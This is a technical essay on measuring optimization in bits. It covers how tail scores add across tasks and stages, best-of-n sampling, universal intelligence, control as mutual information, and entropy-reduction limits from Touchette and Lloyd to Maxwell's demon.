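In the second row, the coin-by-coin score is based on the probability that 90 particular coins land heads, which is 1 in 2⁹⁰. For the total, any ten coins can fail. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten coins out of a hundred, or roughly 2⁴⁴, so about 2⁴⁴ of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences are good enough, and the total's score is about 56 bits.

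Sanov's theorem explains why the last column approaches 0.531. It applies to n independent draws from a distribution p and a set of possible frequencies, such as "at least 90 per cent heads". As n grows, the chance that the observed frequencies fall in the set shrinks roughly as 2^(−nD), where D is the smallest KL divergence D(p′||p) of any distribution p′ in the set. Here p is a fair coin, and the closest distribution in the set is a coin that lands heads exactly 90 per cent of the time, so D is the 0.531 bits calculated earlier.

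The theorem allows a correction that grows much more slowly than n. For a hundred coins, the correction is 2.8 bits, which raises the score from 53.1 to 55.9. For ten thousand coins, it is about 6 bits, which hardly matters in a score of more than 5,000.

So the tail score is additive in a limited sense. For a large number of identical tasks ranked by total utility, doubling the number of tasks at the same success rate roughly doubles the score. However, the score per task is Garrabrant's measure with the two distributions swapped, not the tail score of a single task. This gives that measure a concrete meaning. At 0.531 bits per coin, the chance that fair coins land heads at least 90 per cent of the time falls by a factor of about 2^0.531 for each coin added to a long run.

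For the bits to add, the tasks also have to go equally well. Suppose half the coins land heads 90 per cent of the time and the rest are fair. The total comes to 70 per cent heads, and the score per coin tends to 0.119 bits as the number of coins grows. Averaging the separate scores of the two halves, 0.531 and 0 bits, would give 0.266. The score from the total is lower because chance is more likely to produce 70 per cent heads through a moderate excess of heads across all the coins than through a large excess in one half.

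### One stage after another

Stages of a single task are easier to add than separate tasks. Altair's relative optimization, the difference between two tail scores, shows why. If P(x) is the baseline probability of a state at least as good as x, a move from x to y scores

log₂(1/P(y)) − log₂(1/P(x)) = log₂(P(x)/P(y)).

A car that goes from place 1 to place 5, then to place 7 and finally to place 8 gains 1 bit at each step. The total is 3 bits, the same as for going straight from place 1 to place 8, because the score of each intermediate place is added once and subtracted once. If the car moves down the ordering, it loses bits and regains them when it returns. Staying put or moving between tied places scores 0.

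P(y)/P(x) is also the chance that a baseline draw is at least as good as y, given that it is at least as good as x. Each step is therefore itself a surprisal, and the steps add because conditional probabilities multiply.

The cancellation works only if each intermediate state has a single score. Suppose we score the first stage against random driving from the starting point, and moving from place 1 to place 5 gains 1 bit. We then score the second stage against random driving from place 5, which reaches place 8 half the time and otherwise leaves the car where it is. Reaching place 8 now gains only 1 bit, so the two stages total 2 bits instead of 3. The change of baseline lowered the score of place 5 from 1 bit to 0 and the score of place 8 from 3 bits to 1.

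Altair allows the baseline to change with time, since an observer may expect a system to drift, but notes that the formula's neat properties assume one fixed distribution. If each state is scored against the baseline for its own moment, the intermediate terms still cancel when the steps are added, but a process can gain bits without changing state. For example, if toys tend to spread across a floor during the day, a room that stays tidy from morning to evening becomes more improbable by the hour, and so gains bits. Someone who wants to reward maintenance may welcome this, but it gives up the rule that an unchanged state scores 0.

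Subtracting a system's usual drift, as Altair's counterfactual optimization does, also prevents scores from adding across stages, but in a different way. In the crater example, a probe that starts at place 1 scores 1.09 bits, its gain of 3 minus the average gain of 1.91. In a second, equally long period, the probe gains nothing because it is already at the bottom, so subtracting the same average gives −1.91. The two periods total −0.82 bits, but scoring them as one long period gives 1.09. For the stage scores to add, the second average would have to cover only the states that the first stage actually ends in.

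*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* defines the "work" of an optimizer in much the same way as relative optimization, by comparing the set of states at least as good as the old state with the set at least as good as the new one. According to the paper, work has no numerical value until someone specifies the possible configurations, the events, the probability measure and the objective functions, so it isn't a property of the optimizer alone. Adding the work of two stages requires all four to stay the same.

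### Bits per minute

Because bits add across stages, we can also measure the average number gained per unit of time. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* reserves the term "optimization power" for this rate. A driver who takes 20 minutes to get from place 1 to place 5 and 10 more to reach place 8 has a power of 0.05 bits per minute in the first stage, 0.2 in the second, and 0.1 over the whole ride.

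Altair sketches three curves that end high in the ordering. One rises exponentially, a pattern he thinks is very common and hopes to explain with theorems. Another falls for a while and then overtakes the first, like an investor who accepts early losses for later gains. The third stays low until it suddenly shoots up, as it might if an agent were gathering knowledge and resources before using them. He suggests that a dip followed by a recovery could be a sign of an agent. It is a weak sign by itself, because a ball that rolls through a small valley into a deeper one can produce the same pattern. If the ordering ranks lower points higher, the ball moves down the ordering as it climbs out of the first valley.

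These rates depend heavily on which states the ordering treats as equal. Altair ranks the states of the rocket's journey by whether the samples are safely back on Earth, and treats all other states as equally bad. On that ranking, the rocket has no power during the launch or the flight and gets all its bits at the moment of landing. Ranking states by distance from Earth would spread the same bits over the journey. A state's tail score doesn't include what the state is likely to lead to, so important things can happen while the measured power is low.

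Exponential growth can't last long on a short scale either. A driver who started at 0.1 bits per minute and doubled that rate every minute would use up all 3 bits of the ride in under five minutes.

### Running the same machine again

Additivity seems to imply that solving a puzzle twice gives a machine twice the power, which is why the commenter with the simplified Rubik's cube preferred an average. The same commenter saw nothing odd in adding up the games that one person plays in a lifetime, because each is a part of the world that the person affects. But it seemed wrong to the commenter to upload a person's brain, run it through the same history a hundred times, and conclude that it had become a hundred times as powerful.

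The bits a process has produced can accumulate into a total, whereas a machine's ability is a rate, such as its expected tail score per puzzle. Applying the measure to a human life requires choosing whether the unit is a game, a year or the whole life.

Yudkowsky's remark that Deep Blue's programmers made one effort, while Deep Blue had to optimize each game afresh, raises a further problem, because the two points of view imply different baselines. For Deep Blue, the baseline picks moves at random, separately for each game. If it wins any given game with a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, a hundred wins score 3,000 bits. For the programmers, the baseline picks a chess program at random and uses it for every game. If one program in 2³⁰ always wins and the rest always lose, a hundred wins score 30 bits, the same as a single win, because any program that wins the first game also wins the others.

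The numbers are invented, and real programs fall between these extremes, but the example shows that the disagreement is about which baseline to use. Under the second baseline, the games aren't independent, so summing their scores counts the discovery of the program a hundred times. The first baseline is suited to measuring what Deep Blue does in its games, and the second to measuring what its programmers achieved.

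Adding the two figures would be a mistake, since the programming produced the wins. The chain extends back from Deep Blue to its programmers, and from them to natural selection. A critic of the idea of "cognitive work" asked where in such a chain the work is supposed to come from. The critic pointed out that physicists can track work because they have the laws of thermodynamics, but that nobody has stated comparable laws for optimization.

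The critic's other example compares two neural networks that have had the same amount of training, one of them on useful data. The other learned to reproduce labels from a cryptographic random number generator, in which no amount of ordinary training will find a pattern. By one way of counting, both have been optimized equally, but the second is useless. This is a good argument against treating bits as interchangeable, because each network's bits measure improvement on a different ordering of outcomes.

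### The best of a thousand tries

A process can also make a thousand attempts at one task and keep the best. AI developers call this best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers, a reward function scores each one, and the developers use the answer with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures "how much optimization we have done" by the KL divergence between the distribution of answers chosen this way and the model's original distribution.

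For the best of 1,000 draws from a continuous baseline, three reasonable calculations give three answers: 9.97, 10.8 and 8.5 bits.

The first is log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, based on the idea that the best of a thousand draws should be about a one-in-a-thousand result. More exactly, if we make one more draw, each of the 1,001 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one beats the old best with probability 1/1,001. This is the average tail probability of the best draw, and its negative base-2 logarithm is also 9.97 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) likewise prove, in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, that the best of n answers from a language model beats a fresh answer at most n times in n + 1.

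Averaging the tail scores themselves gives a higher figure. Measured with natural logarithms, the tail score of one random draw has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that fails at a constant rate. The best of n draws corresponds to the last of n such bulbs to fail. While all n are burning, the average wait for the first failure is 1/n. The next takes 1/(n − 1) on average, and so on, until the last bulb takes 1. The expected tail score is therefore

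(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / ln 2 bits,

where dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. For n = 1 this is the familiar 1.44 bits of a random draw, and for n = 1,000 it is 10.8.

To calculate the KL divergence, give each draw a percentile τ between 0 and 1. The best of n draws is below τ only if all n are, which has a probability of τⁿ. The density of the best draw is the slope of this curve, n·τ^(n−1), while the density of a single draw is 1 everywhere. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between them, and since ln τ averages −1/n for the best draw, it comes to

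[ln n − (n − 1)/n] / ln 2 bits.

With 1,000 draws this is 8.5 bits, which is lower than the other two because the best draw doesn't have to pass a fixed threshold and is sometimes fairly ordinary.

| Draws | log₂ n | Expected tail score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.23 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 10.80 | 8.52 |
| 2,000 | 10.97 | 11.80 | 9.52 |
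| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 20.76 | 18.49 |

For large n the three columns stay a fixed distance apart, and doubling the draws adds about one bit to each. The difference between two large searches is therefore the same in every column, but mixing columns can produce an error of more than two bits. The slow growth limits best-of-n sampling. With reinforcement learning, OpenAI typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, before the results began to get worse by the true standard. Matching that with best-of-n sampling would take about 60,000 draws.

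Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper limit when the outcomes are discrete, and that it can be far too high. In their simplest example, the best of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is practically certain to be heads, which diverges from the baseline by 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.5. The formula is accurate when every outcome is so improbable that the draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. With the ten toys and their 1,024 equally likely arrangements, the best of 1,000 random arrangements has a divergence of 7.8 bits and an expected tail score of 8.7.

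A searcher who knows the threshold for the best thousandth of results can score higher by drawing until a result reaches it than by always stopping after 1,000 draws. Drawing until success also takes 1,000 draws on average, but it has a divergence of 9.97 bits and an expected tail score of 11.4. The scores are higher because the searcher never accepts a result below the threshold and doesn't waste draws after succeeding.

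Whether bits add across two rounds of selection depends on the measure. Choosing the best of 10 draws, repeating this 100 times and choosing the best of the 100 results is the same as choosing the best of 1,000 draws. The values of log₂ n add correctly, 3.32 and 6.64 making 9.97. The expected tail scores of the two rounds add up to 11.7, which is more than the expected tail score for the best of 1,000, and the divergences add up to 7.2, which is less than the divergence for the best of 1,000. One commenter who had worked with this model warned that even the numbers of draws may not multiply for real optimizers. If the first optimizer keeps producing nearly the same option, choosing the best of a hundred of its results adds almost nothing.

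*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* uses repeated sampling as a simple model of thinking harder about a decision without gathering new data. A plan made in five minutes is better than one made in a second, but a plan made in a century would be little better than one made in a year. In the model, a hundred times as much thinking adds about 6.6 bits.

How the searcher uses the attempts can matter far more than their number. Someone who tosses a hundred coins 1,000 times and keeps the best set will typically have about 66 heads. Someone who keeps each coin that lands heads and tosses only the others again has about a 90% chance of having a hundred heads after ten rounds. A hundred heads is a 100-bit result, and someone choosing among complete sets would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to match it. The second searcher selects on each coin separately, so the gains from the parts of the task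 add up.

### Adding performance instead of bits

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided the logarithm altogether. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines a measure of how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is a computable rule that responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward, so it includes the goal as well as the surroundings. The measure is

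Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all environments μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. V is the total reward the agent can expect, and the definition admits only environments in which that total never exceeds 1.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. In a 5-bit environment, raising an agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 1 adds 1/64 to the total. In a 25-bit environment, the same improvement adds about a millionth of that. Deep Blue scores very low because it gets a high reward only in chess, whose rules make it a fairly complex environment, and fails in simple games that a basic learning program would soon pick up. The measure formalizes Yudkowsky's point that intelligence has to work across domains.

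The bits in this formula describe the environments. The agent's performance enters as plain expected reward, so rewards from successive stages add. If a coin toss selects one of two agents before the start, the combined agent scores the average of the two. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines the general class of such measures, in which the environments can have any nonnegative weights. Running an agent a second time doesn't raise its score, because the score is an expectation over what the agent would do.

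But the sum is a weighted total over environments the agent might face, not over tasks it carries out together. Playing two games at once would be another environment with its own weight. The measure also has no baseline. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that does nothing gets that reward too, but the tail score would give it 0 bits because every outcome is tied.

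The weights depend on which universal computer is used to define complexity. Switching to another changes every complexity by at most a constant, but a change of just 20 bits can multiply a weight by about a million. Using a computer with the rules of chess built in could give Deep Blue a very high score. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition that nobody can apply directly to real agents.

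### A rule for sequences

MacDermott and Oldenziel ended their 2023 work by recommending that somebody extend their requirements from one event to a series of them, which they considered the most interesting direction left. Shannon's measure adds over independent events, and it seemed natural to ask something similar of optimization. They hadn't worked out how to state it. One form they suggested uses three distributions in a row:

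OP(p₁, p₃, u) = OP(p₁, p₂, u) + OP(p₂, p₃, u).

They also suspected that a rule of this sort would explain why Altair wanted constant power to produce exponential growth. A simple example supports this. Suppose expected utility rises from 10 to 20 and then to 40. Altair's ratio, in the version they adapted, gives 1 for each step but 3 for the whole. The logarithm of the growth factor gives 1 bit for each step and 2 for the whole, so it adds across steps, and utility that gains bits at a constant rate grows exponentially. The logarithm still depends on where the utility scale has its zero.

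The rule narrows the set of formulas that meet their six requirements. Each of those formulas divides the gain in expected utility by a unit that may depend on the baseline. The second step starts from a different baseline, p₂, so the scores for the two steps add only if the unit is the same for both. This excludes the standard deviation and leaves units that depend only on the utility function, such as the difference in utility between the worst and best outcomes. Garrabrant's measure fails the rule. It gives 0.737 bits for raising a coin's chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent in one step, but a total of 0.347 bits for doing so in two steps by way of 70 per cent, and the total shrinks towards 0 as the steps get smaller.

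Independent tasks cause a more serious conflict. Suppose the utility of two tasks together is the sum of their separate utilities, and their scores must add too. If the second task stays at its baseline, the pair must have the same score as the first task, so the pair and the first task must have the same unit. By the same argument, the pair and the second task must have the same unit, so all tasks would share one unit. But doubling a task's utilities has to double its unit, or the score would change with the scale. Therefore, no formula that meets the six requirements can also give scores that add over independent tasks of this kind.

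Gains measured in standard deviations do not simply add. A coin with a 90 per cent chance of heads has an expected number of heads 0.8 standard deviations above that of a fair coin. For a hundred such coins, the expected number is 8 standard deviations above that of a hundred fair ones, not 80, because the gain grows in proportion to the number of coins while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

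No general rule for sequences seems to have appeared since. The closest later work is *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which extends its measure to Markov decision processes, a standard model of a system that makes one decision after another. The measure scores how well a goal predicts those decisions, but it does not specify how to combine the optimization done at one step with the optimization done before it.

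## Steering, entropy and information

The measures so far score how well a result meets a given standard, either an ordering or a utility function. Information-theoretic measures can instead score how much the result depends on what the process was trying to do.

Suppose the passenger picks one of the eight places at random and tells the driver to go there. If the driver always obeys, anyone who sees where the car stops can work out what the passenger said, so this driver has 3 bits of control. Another driver goes to place 8 whatever the passenger says. Nobody can learn anything about the instruction from where this car stops, so this driver has 0 bits of control, even though every ride has a tail score of 3 bits if place 8 is the best.

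### Reading the goal from the outcome

Wentworth proposed a definition of this kind. A process receives a random goal G, in the form of a long string of coin tosses. It observes some quantity O and takes an action A, which may depend on both the goal and the observation. A and O then determine the outcome Y, perhaps with some added noise. The number of bits of optimization is the largest value of

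I(G;Y) = H(G) − H(G|Y)

that any rule for choosing actions can achieve. I(G;Y) is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, or the average amount by which seeing the outcome reduces an observer's uncertainty about the goal. The observer sees Y but not O.

Communication engineers call the corresponding quantity channel capacity. The goal is the message, the action is the signal, and O is noise that the sender can see and the receiver can't. By Shannon's channel coding theorem, this capacity is the limit on how fast someone could spell out messages in the outcomes by repeating the process.

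Control adds over independent parts, so two obedient drivers in distant cities have 6 bits between them. But it isn't linear under mixing. Suppose a driver counts the places from the wrong end, so a passenger who asks for place 3 arrives at place 6. This driver also has 3 bits of control, because an observer who knows about the mistake can work out every instruction from the final position. If a hidden coin toss chooses between this driver and the obedient one, each final position leaves two possible instructions, and control drops to 2 bits.

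The smallest example in which observation matters has an action, an observed bit and an outcome that are each 0 or 1. The outcome is 0 if the action matches the observed bit and 1 if it doesn't (an operation called XOR). The observed bit is set by a fair coin toss. A process that can't see the bit has 0 bits of control, because the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever action it takes. A process that can see it can produce whichever outcome the goal requires, so it has 1 bit of control.

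Here, one bit of observation adds one bit of control. Wentworth conjectured that, in general, observing n more bits can add at most n bits of optimization.

### A password worth a million bits

Wentworth found a counterexample to the conjecture, building on a commenter's attempts. In it, a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. The action consists of a message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message; otherwise, it is 0.

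Someone who knows the password controls a million bits, while someone who has to guess it has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right and so controls about a billionth of a bit on average. Observing the password's 50 bits therefore multiplies control by 2⁵⁰ instead of adding 50 bits to it.

Knowing part of the password helps too:

| Password bits known | Control (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000009 |
| 20 | 0.0009 |
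| 30 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 977 |
| 49 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 |

Each additional bit doubles the chance of guessing the rest, and so doubles control. The last bit alone is worth half a million.

Observing O can more than double a process's control, since control rises from 0 to 1 in the XOR example. One commenter suggested that doubling might be the limit, because a process that can't observe O can always bet on one value and do whatever would be best if the bet were right. If O has two equally likely values, the bet succeeds half the time, so the process should get at least half the control it would have with the observation. This reasoning fails in the XOR example because a wrong guess produces the opposite outcome, which looks just like a success with the opposite goal, whereas a wrong guess in the password example produces a recognizable 0.

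dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, studied this kind of rule on a single tape of bits and accepted that one observed bit can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimization. However, dr s argued that this works only if the world already contains something like a lock. A bank password or the combination of a safe has large effects because other people have arranged for it to have them. Writing out the rules of such a world in full would take more bits than the password unlocks. In one version of the model, it takes four addresses on the tape for every bit controlled. dr s doubted that this was a general law, since people can often compress rules, and a thief can use a stolen game account without knowing the game's source code.

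The reply explains where the leverage comes from, but it doesn't support the conjecture, because the conjecture compares control with and without the observation in the same world. The reply does apply to the village idiot with the bank password, since most of what he can do with the money depends on the bank, the currency and the shops, and he contributed to none of them.

### A bit of entropy for a bit of knowledge

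The one-for-one rate does hold, in a certain sense, for a different quantity, the reduction in a system's entropy. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd asked how much a controller can reduce that entropy. They argued that controlling a system requires making it settle into a few definite states when it could have started in many.

Let X be the initial state of the system, A the controller's action and Y the final state. A blind policy chooses A without any information about X. It may always take the same action or toss a coin, but I(X;A) is 0. Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. The theorem is

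H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

B is necessary because some systems lose entropy without anyone looking at them. The crater removes 3 bits of entropy by sending a probe from any of eight equally likely places to the bottom, and nobody has to know where the probe started.

In a later paper, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a proof that needs only a few steps:

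1. Take only the occasions on which the controller chooses a particular action a. The action is the same on all of them, so the controller does exactly what a blind policy would do if the initial states had the distribution p(x|a). The entropy therefore falls by at most B on these occasions.
2. Averaging over the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
3. Knowing the action can't increase average uncertainty about the final state, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A).
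4. Therefore H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B, and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information I(X;A).

Their main example is the XOR case again, with a controller that can either flip a random bit or leave it alone. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so B is 0. A controller that sees the bit can always set it to 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it supplies 0.531 bits of information, and the controller removes 0.531 bits of entropy.

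A controller can also waste information. Suppose a deviation and the sensor's random error in measuring it both follow bell curves and are typically the same size. Each reading then supplies half a bit of information about the deviation. Correcting by the full reading removes no entropy, because it replaces the old deviation with an error that is typically as large, while correcting by half the reading removes half a bit, which uses all the information the reading supplied.

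In a chaotic system, B can be negative, because uncertainty grows whatever a blind controller does. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a simple chaotic equation, and tried to hold it near an unstable point. At one setting, uncertainty grows by about 0.59 bits per step, so the controller needs at least that much new information per step to keep the system from drifting away. To get it, the controller must measure the position to within an interval about a third narrower than the range in which it keeps the system. A controller whose sensor reported only which interval the system was in came close to this minimum.

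### What the blind policy may assume

*Proof Explained* uses a guessing game to test how much can be inferred about a controller from the theorem. A computer picks a random string of 5 bits, and the policy enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. B is 1 bit. If the computer is equally likely to have picked 11111 or 00000, a blind policy can achieve this by always entering 11111.

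Suppose a policy sees the first four bits and always guesses that the last is 1. The entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17, so the theorem implies that the policy has at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, though it has 4. An observer can get a better estimate by changing the starting distribution. For example, if all the computer's strings end in 1, the policy always guesses correctly and removes 4 bits, which implies at least 3 bits of information.

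The theorem would be false if it compared the policy with the best blind policy from the same starting distribution. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability, and any mistake replaces its string with a random one of the 31 strings other than 00000. A policy that sees the computer's choice always produces 00000, so it removes 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information. The best a blind policy can do is guess one of the two strings, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48 bits. The 1 bit of information therefore lowers the final entropy by 3.48 bits relative to the best blind policy.

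So the one-for-one rate depends on giving the blind policy its most favourable start. In this game, that is one where the computer's string is already certain, so B is 0.

The same allowance explains why the password doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a memory chip that contains a million random bits. Someone who knows the password can set every bit to 0, removing a million bits of entropy with 50 bits of information. B covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is certain to be a particular string. A blind policy that enters that string also removes a million bits, so B is at least a million. The theorem therefore holds, but we can't use it to tell how much knowing the password helps.

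In Wentworth's own version, knowing the password hardly changes the entropy. For any one goal, a person who knows the password is certain to produce the chosen message and a person who doesn't is almost certain to produce 0, so the output has almost no entropy in either case. Entropy doesn't measure the enormous number of messages that the password lets a person choose among.

A theorem in *Do-Divergence* connects the two accounts. It compares a policy with an imitator that takes each action as often as the policy does but ignores the observations. The KL divergence of the policy's outcomes from the imitator's is at most the mutual information between the policy's actions and its observations. That mutual information equals the KL divergence of the policy's joint distribution over actions and observations from the imitator's. The same rules turn actions and observations into outcomes in both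 cases, and applying the same rules to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them.

For one fixed message, someone who knows the password succeeds every time, while the imitator, who enters a random password, succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. The divergence is therefore 50 bits. The tail score is also 50 bits if the imitator is the baseline and that message is the best outcome. So 50 bits of observation give 50 bits of progress towards any single goal. The million bits in Wentworth's measure reflect how many different goals the same 50 bits would serve.

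### Low entropy without success

Because entropy ignores the ranking of outcomes, reducing it is not the same as achieving a goal. The best strategy can even have high entropy. Suppose a poker player with a pair of nines raises, and an opponent answers with a much larger raise. The strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run is to raise again, call or fold, each some of the time. If a player always does the same thing in this position, their choices have zero entropy and they are easy to exploit.

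Touchette and Lloyd recognized that a controller might have other aims, such as bringing the system's distribution close to a target. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions.

Readers of an explanation of the theorem found that simply replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't work. The gain in expected utility under any policy is an average over pairs of an initial state and an action, so at least one pair must have a gain as large as the average. A blind policy can always take the action in that pair, and if B still allows the most favourable start, it also gets the matching initial state. No policy can therefore gain more than B, however much information it has. The inequality is true, but we learn nothing about information from it. Entropy avoids this problem because a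 system that is certain to start in one state has no entropy to remove.

The same thing happens with description length, since the average length of a description under a fixed code is also linear under mixing.

### Aiming at a distribution

In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a version of the theorem for policies that aim at a goal distribution, which can be certain success or a mixture such as the poker player's. In each situation s, the policy's loss is D(goal||outcomes in s), the KL divergence of the goal from the distribution of outcomes the policy produces there. L is the average loss over all situations. If the goal is certain success, the loss in a situation is log₂ of one over the chance of success, so a policy that succeeds half the time in every situation has a loss of 1 bit.

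Let L_blind be the smallest average loss that any blind policy can achieve. If S is the situation and A the action, then

I(S;A) ≥ L_blind − L − C·√L,

where C depends on how likely the various situations are and on the unit of information. In contrast to the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, the blind policy faces the same situations, with the same probabilities, as the policy under study. The full theorem also covers baseline policies that have some of the information, and then gives a minimum for what the better policy must know beyond that.

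The last term corrects for imperfect policies. The proof has to replace an average over the goal distribution with an average over the outcomes the policy produces, and the two can differ by an amount that grows with the square root of the loss. Another version of the theorem indicates that some correction of this size is unavoidable. A perfect policy has L = 0, so the correction disappears and the policy must have at least L_blind bits of information.

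Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and someone can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. They succeed if they go out with an umbrella in rain or without one in dry weather. The best blind policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit, so someone who always succeeds must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. If they succeed 99 per cent of the time in either weather, the correction lowers the guaranteed amount to roughly three quarters of a bit, though the true minimum is 0.92 bits.

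The Touchette-Lloyd theorem gives no useful bound here. Someone who always stays at home always fails, so the outcome is perfectly predictable. This blind policy therefore removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather, while the person who succeeds 99 per cent of the time removes only 0.92 bits. These figures are consistent with the successful person having no information at all.

Someone who always takes the umbrella succeeds on half of all days, as often as the coin tosser, but their loss under the new theorem's measure is infinite because they never succeed in dry weather. The theorem measures success in each situation separately, so it suits tasks in which failing every time in one situation is unacceptable.

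In a second example, an operator has to repair a service with six possible faults and five possible repairs. The faults are equally likely. Four of the repairs fix one fault each, and the fifth fixes the remaining two. The operator always chooses the right repair.

A blind policy does best by choosing each of the first four repairs with probability 1/6 and the fifth with probability 1/3. Its loss is

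L_blind = (4/6)·log₂ 6 + (2/6)·log₂ 3 = 2.25 bits,

so the operator must have at least 2.25 bits of information about the fault. This is exactly the amount the choice of repair reveals. The operator doesn't need the full 2.58 bits that would identify the fault, because two of the faults have the same remedy.

In the older theorem, the operator removes 2.58 bits of entropy, since the service always ends up working. But a blind policy that always chooses the first repair removes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits when the fault is equally likely to be any of the five that this repair doesn't fix, because the service is then certain to stay broken. The theorem therefore guarantees only the difference, 0.26 bits of information.

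When several repairs fix overlapping sets of faults, the best blind policy is harder to find. The 2026 work adapts a known algorithm that starts by giving every action the same probability. Each round increases the probability of actions that succeed where the current policy usually fails, and reduces that of the others. The remaining error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds. In the example above, where every repair starts at 1/5, a single round reaches the best blind policy.

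The guarantee can be very weak when a good blind action exists. Suppose a program labels pictures of cats and dogs, and can accept an existing label that is right 99 per cent of the time. Always accepting it has a loss of 0.0145 bits. A program that looks at every picture and labels it correctly may be using a full bit of information, but the theorem guarantees only 0.0145 bits, because the program could do almost as well without looking.

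These results concern information about the current situation, but a policy can also depend on what actions do. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions, in which every possible set of transition rules is initially equally likely. They prove that a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward function provides exactly n·log₂ m bits of information about those rules. With ten states and four actions, for example, each action is equally likely by symmetry to be the best one in any state, so learning which is best provides 2 bits per state, or 20 bits in total. The figure is the same for every non-constant reward function, so it doesn't measure how demanding the goal is or how much reward the policy earns.

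### Where the entropy goes

In physics, nobody can destroy entropy. *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates this with a switch that will save the world if set to 1 and destroy it if set to 0. Nobody knows the current setting. Someone who forces the switch to 1 removes 1 bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least 1 bit of entropy to appear somewhere else. A single photon of waste heat that escapes into space can carry that entropy away.

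The second law follows from the reversibility of the basic laws of physics, which means that different states never turn into the same state. If the switch ends at 1 whatever its original setting, something else must differ depending on that setting. At room temperature, removing a bit as heat takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, however important the thing the switch controls.

Yudkowsky argues that this exchange is worthwhile because people care about the switch and not the photon. Entropy has gone down relative to their preference ordering, though physical entropy hasn't. He adds that the second law would make optimization impossible if preferences didn't divide the world into things people care about and everything else.

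That claim is too strong if it applies to every ranking that includes the photon. Suppose the switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and there is certainly no photon yet. Two of the four combinations of switch and photon are then possible. A reversible operation could turn those two into any other two, including the top two in a ranking of all four. The second law prevents anyone from making the single best combination certain, but it doesn't prevent improvement. Yudkowsky's claim holds if all four combinations are equally likely at the start, because rearranging them leaves them equally likely.

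Daniel C distinguishes three ways to lower the entropy of part of the world without breaking the second law. For the switch, an agent's memory and the surroundings, the entropies in bits change as follows:

| Method | Switch | Memory | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release waste heat | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Measure and store the result | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Use information already in memory | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

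In the last row, the memory starts with a copy of the switch's setting. The two have 1 bit of entropy each, but only 1 bit together, because they always match. The agent flips the switch if the memory contains a 0 and leaves it alone otherwise. The switch is then certain to be at 1 and the memory still has 1 bit of entropy, so the total is still 1 bit. Using the memory in this way corresponds to the information term in the Touchette-Lloyd theorem. Forcing the switch without looking at it, as in the top row, corresponds to B.

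In James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment, a demon uses measurements of a gas's molecules to decide when to open a small door between two halves of a container, letting molecules pass only to the right until they are all there. If the demon opened and closed the door just as often without looking, all n molecules would end up on the right with a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ. By the theorem in *Do-Divergence*, what the demon sees and what it does must therefore share n or more bits of information. The usual explanation, proposed by the physicist Rolf Landauer, assumes the second law and calculates how much entropy storing the information must produce. The newer theorem doesn't assume the second law or reversible physics, so it also applies to larger systems that people describe with irreversible rules.

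The demon has to keep a record in its memory of where the molecules came from. When the memory is full, the demon can erase the record to make room, which releases waste heat. Daniel C adds that if the molecules started in a regular pattern, the demon can compress the record and continue for longer.

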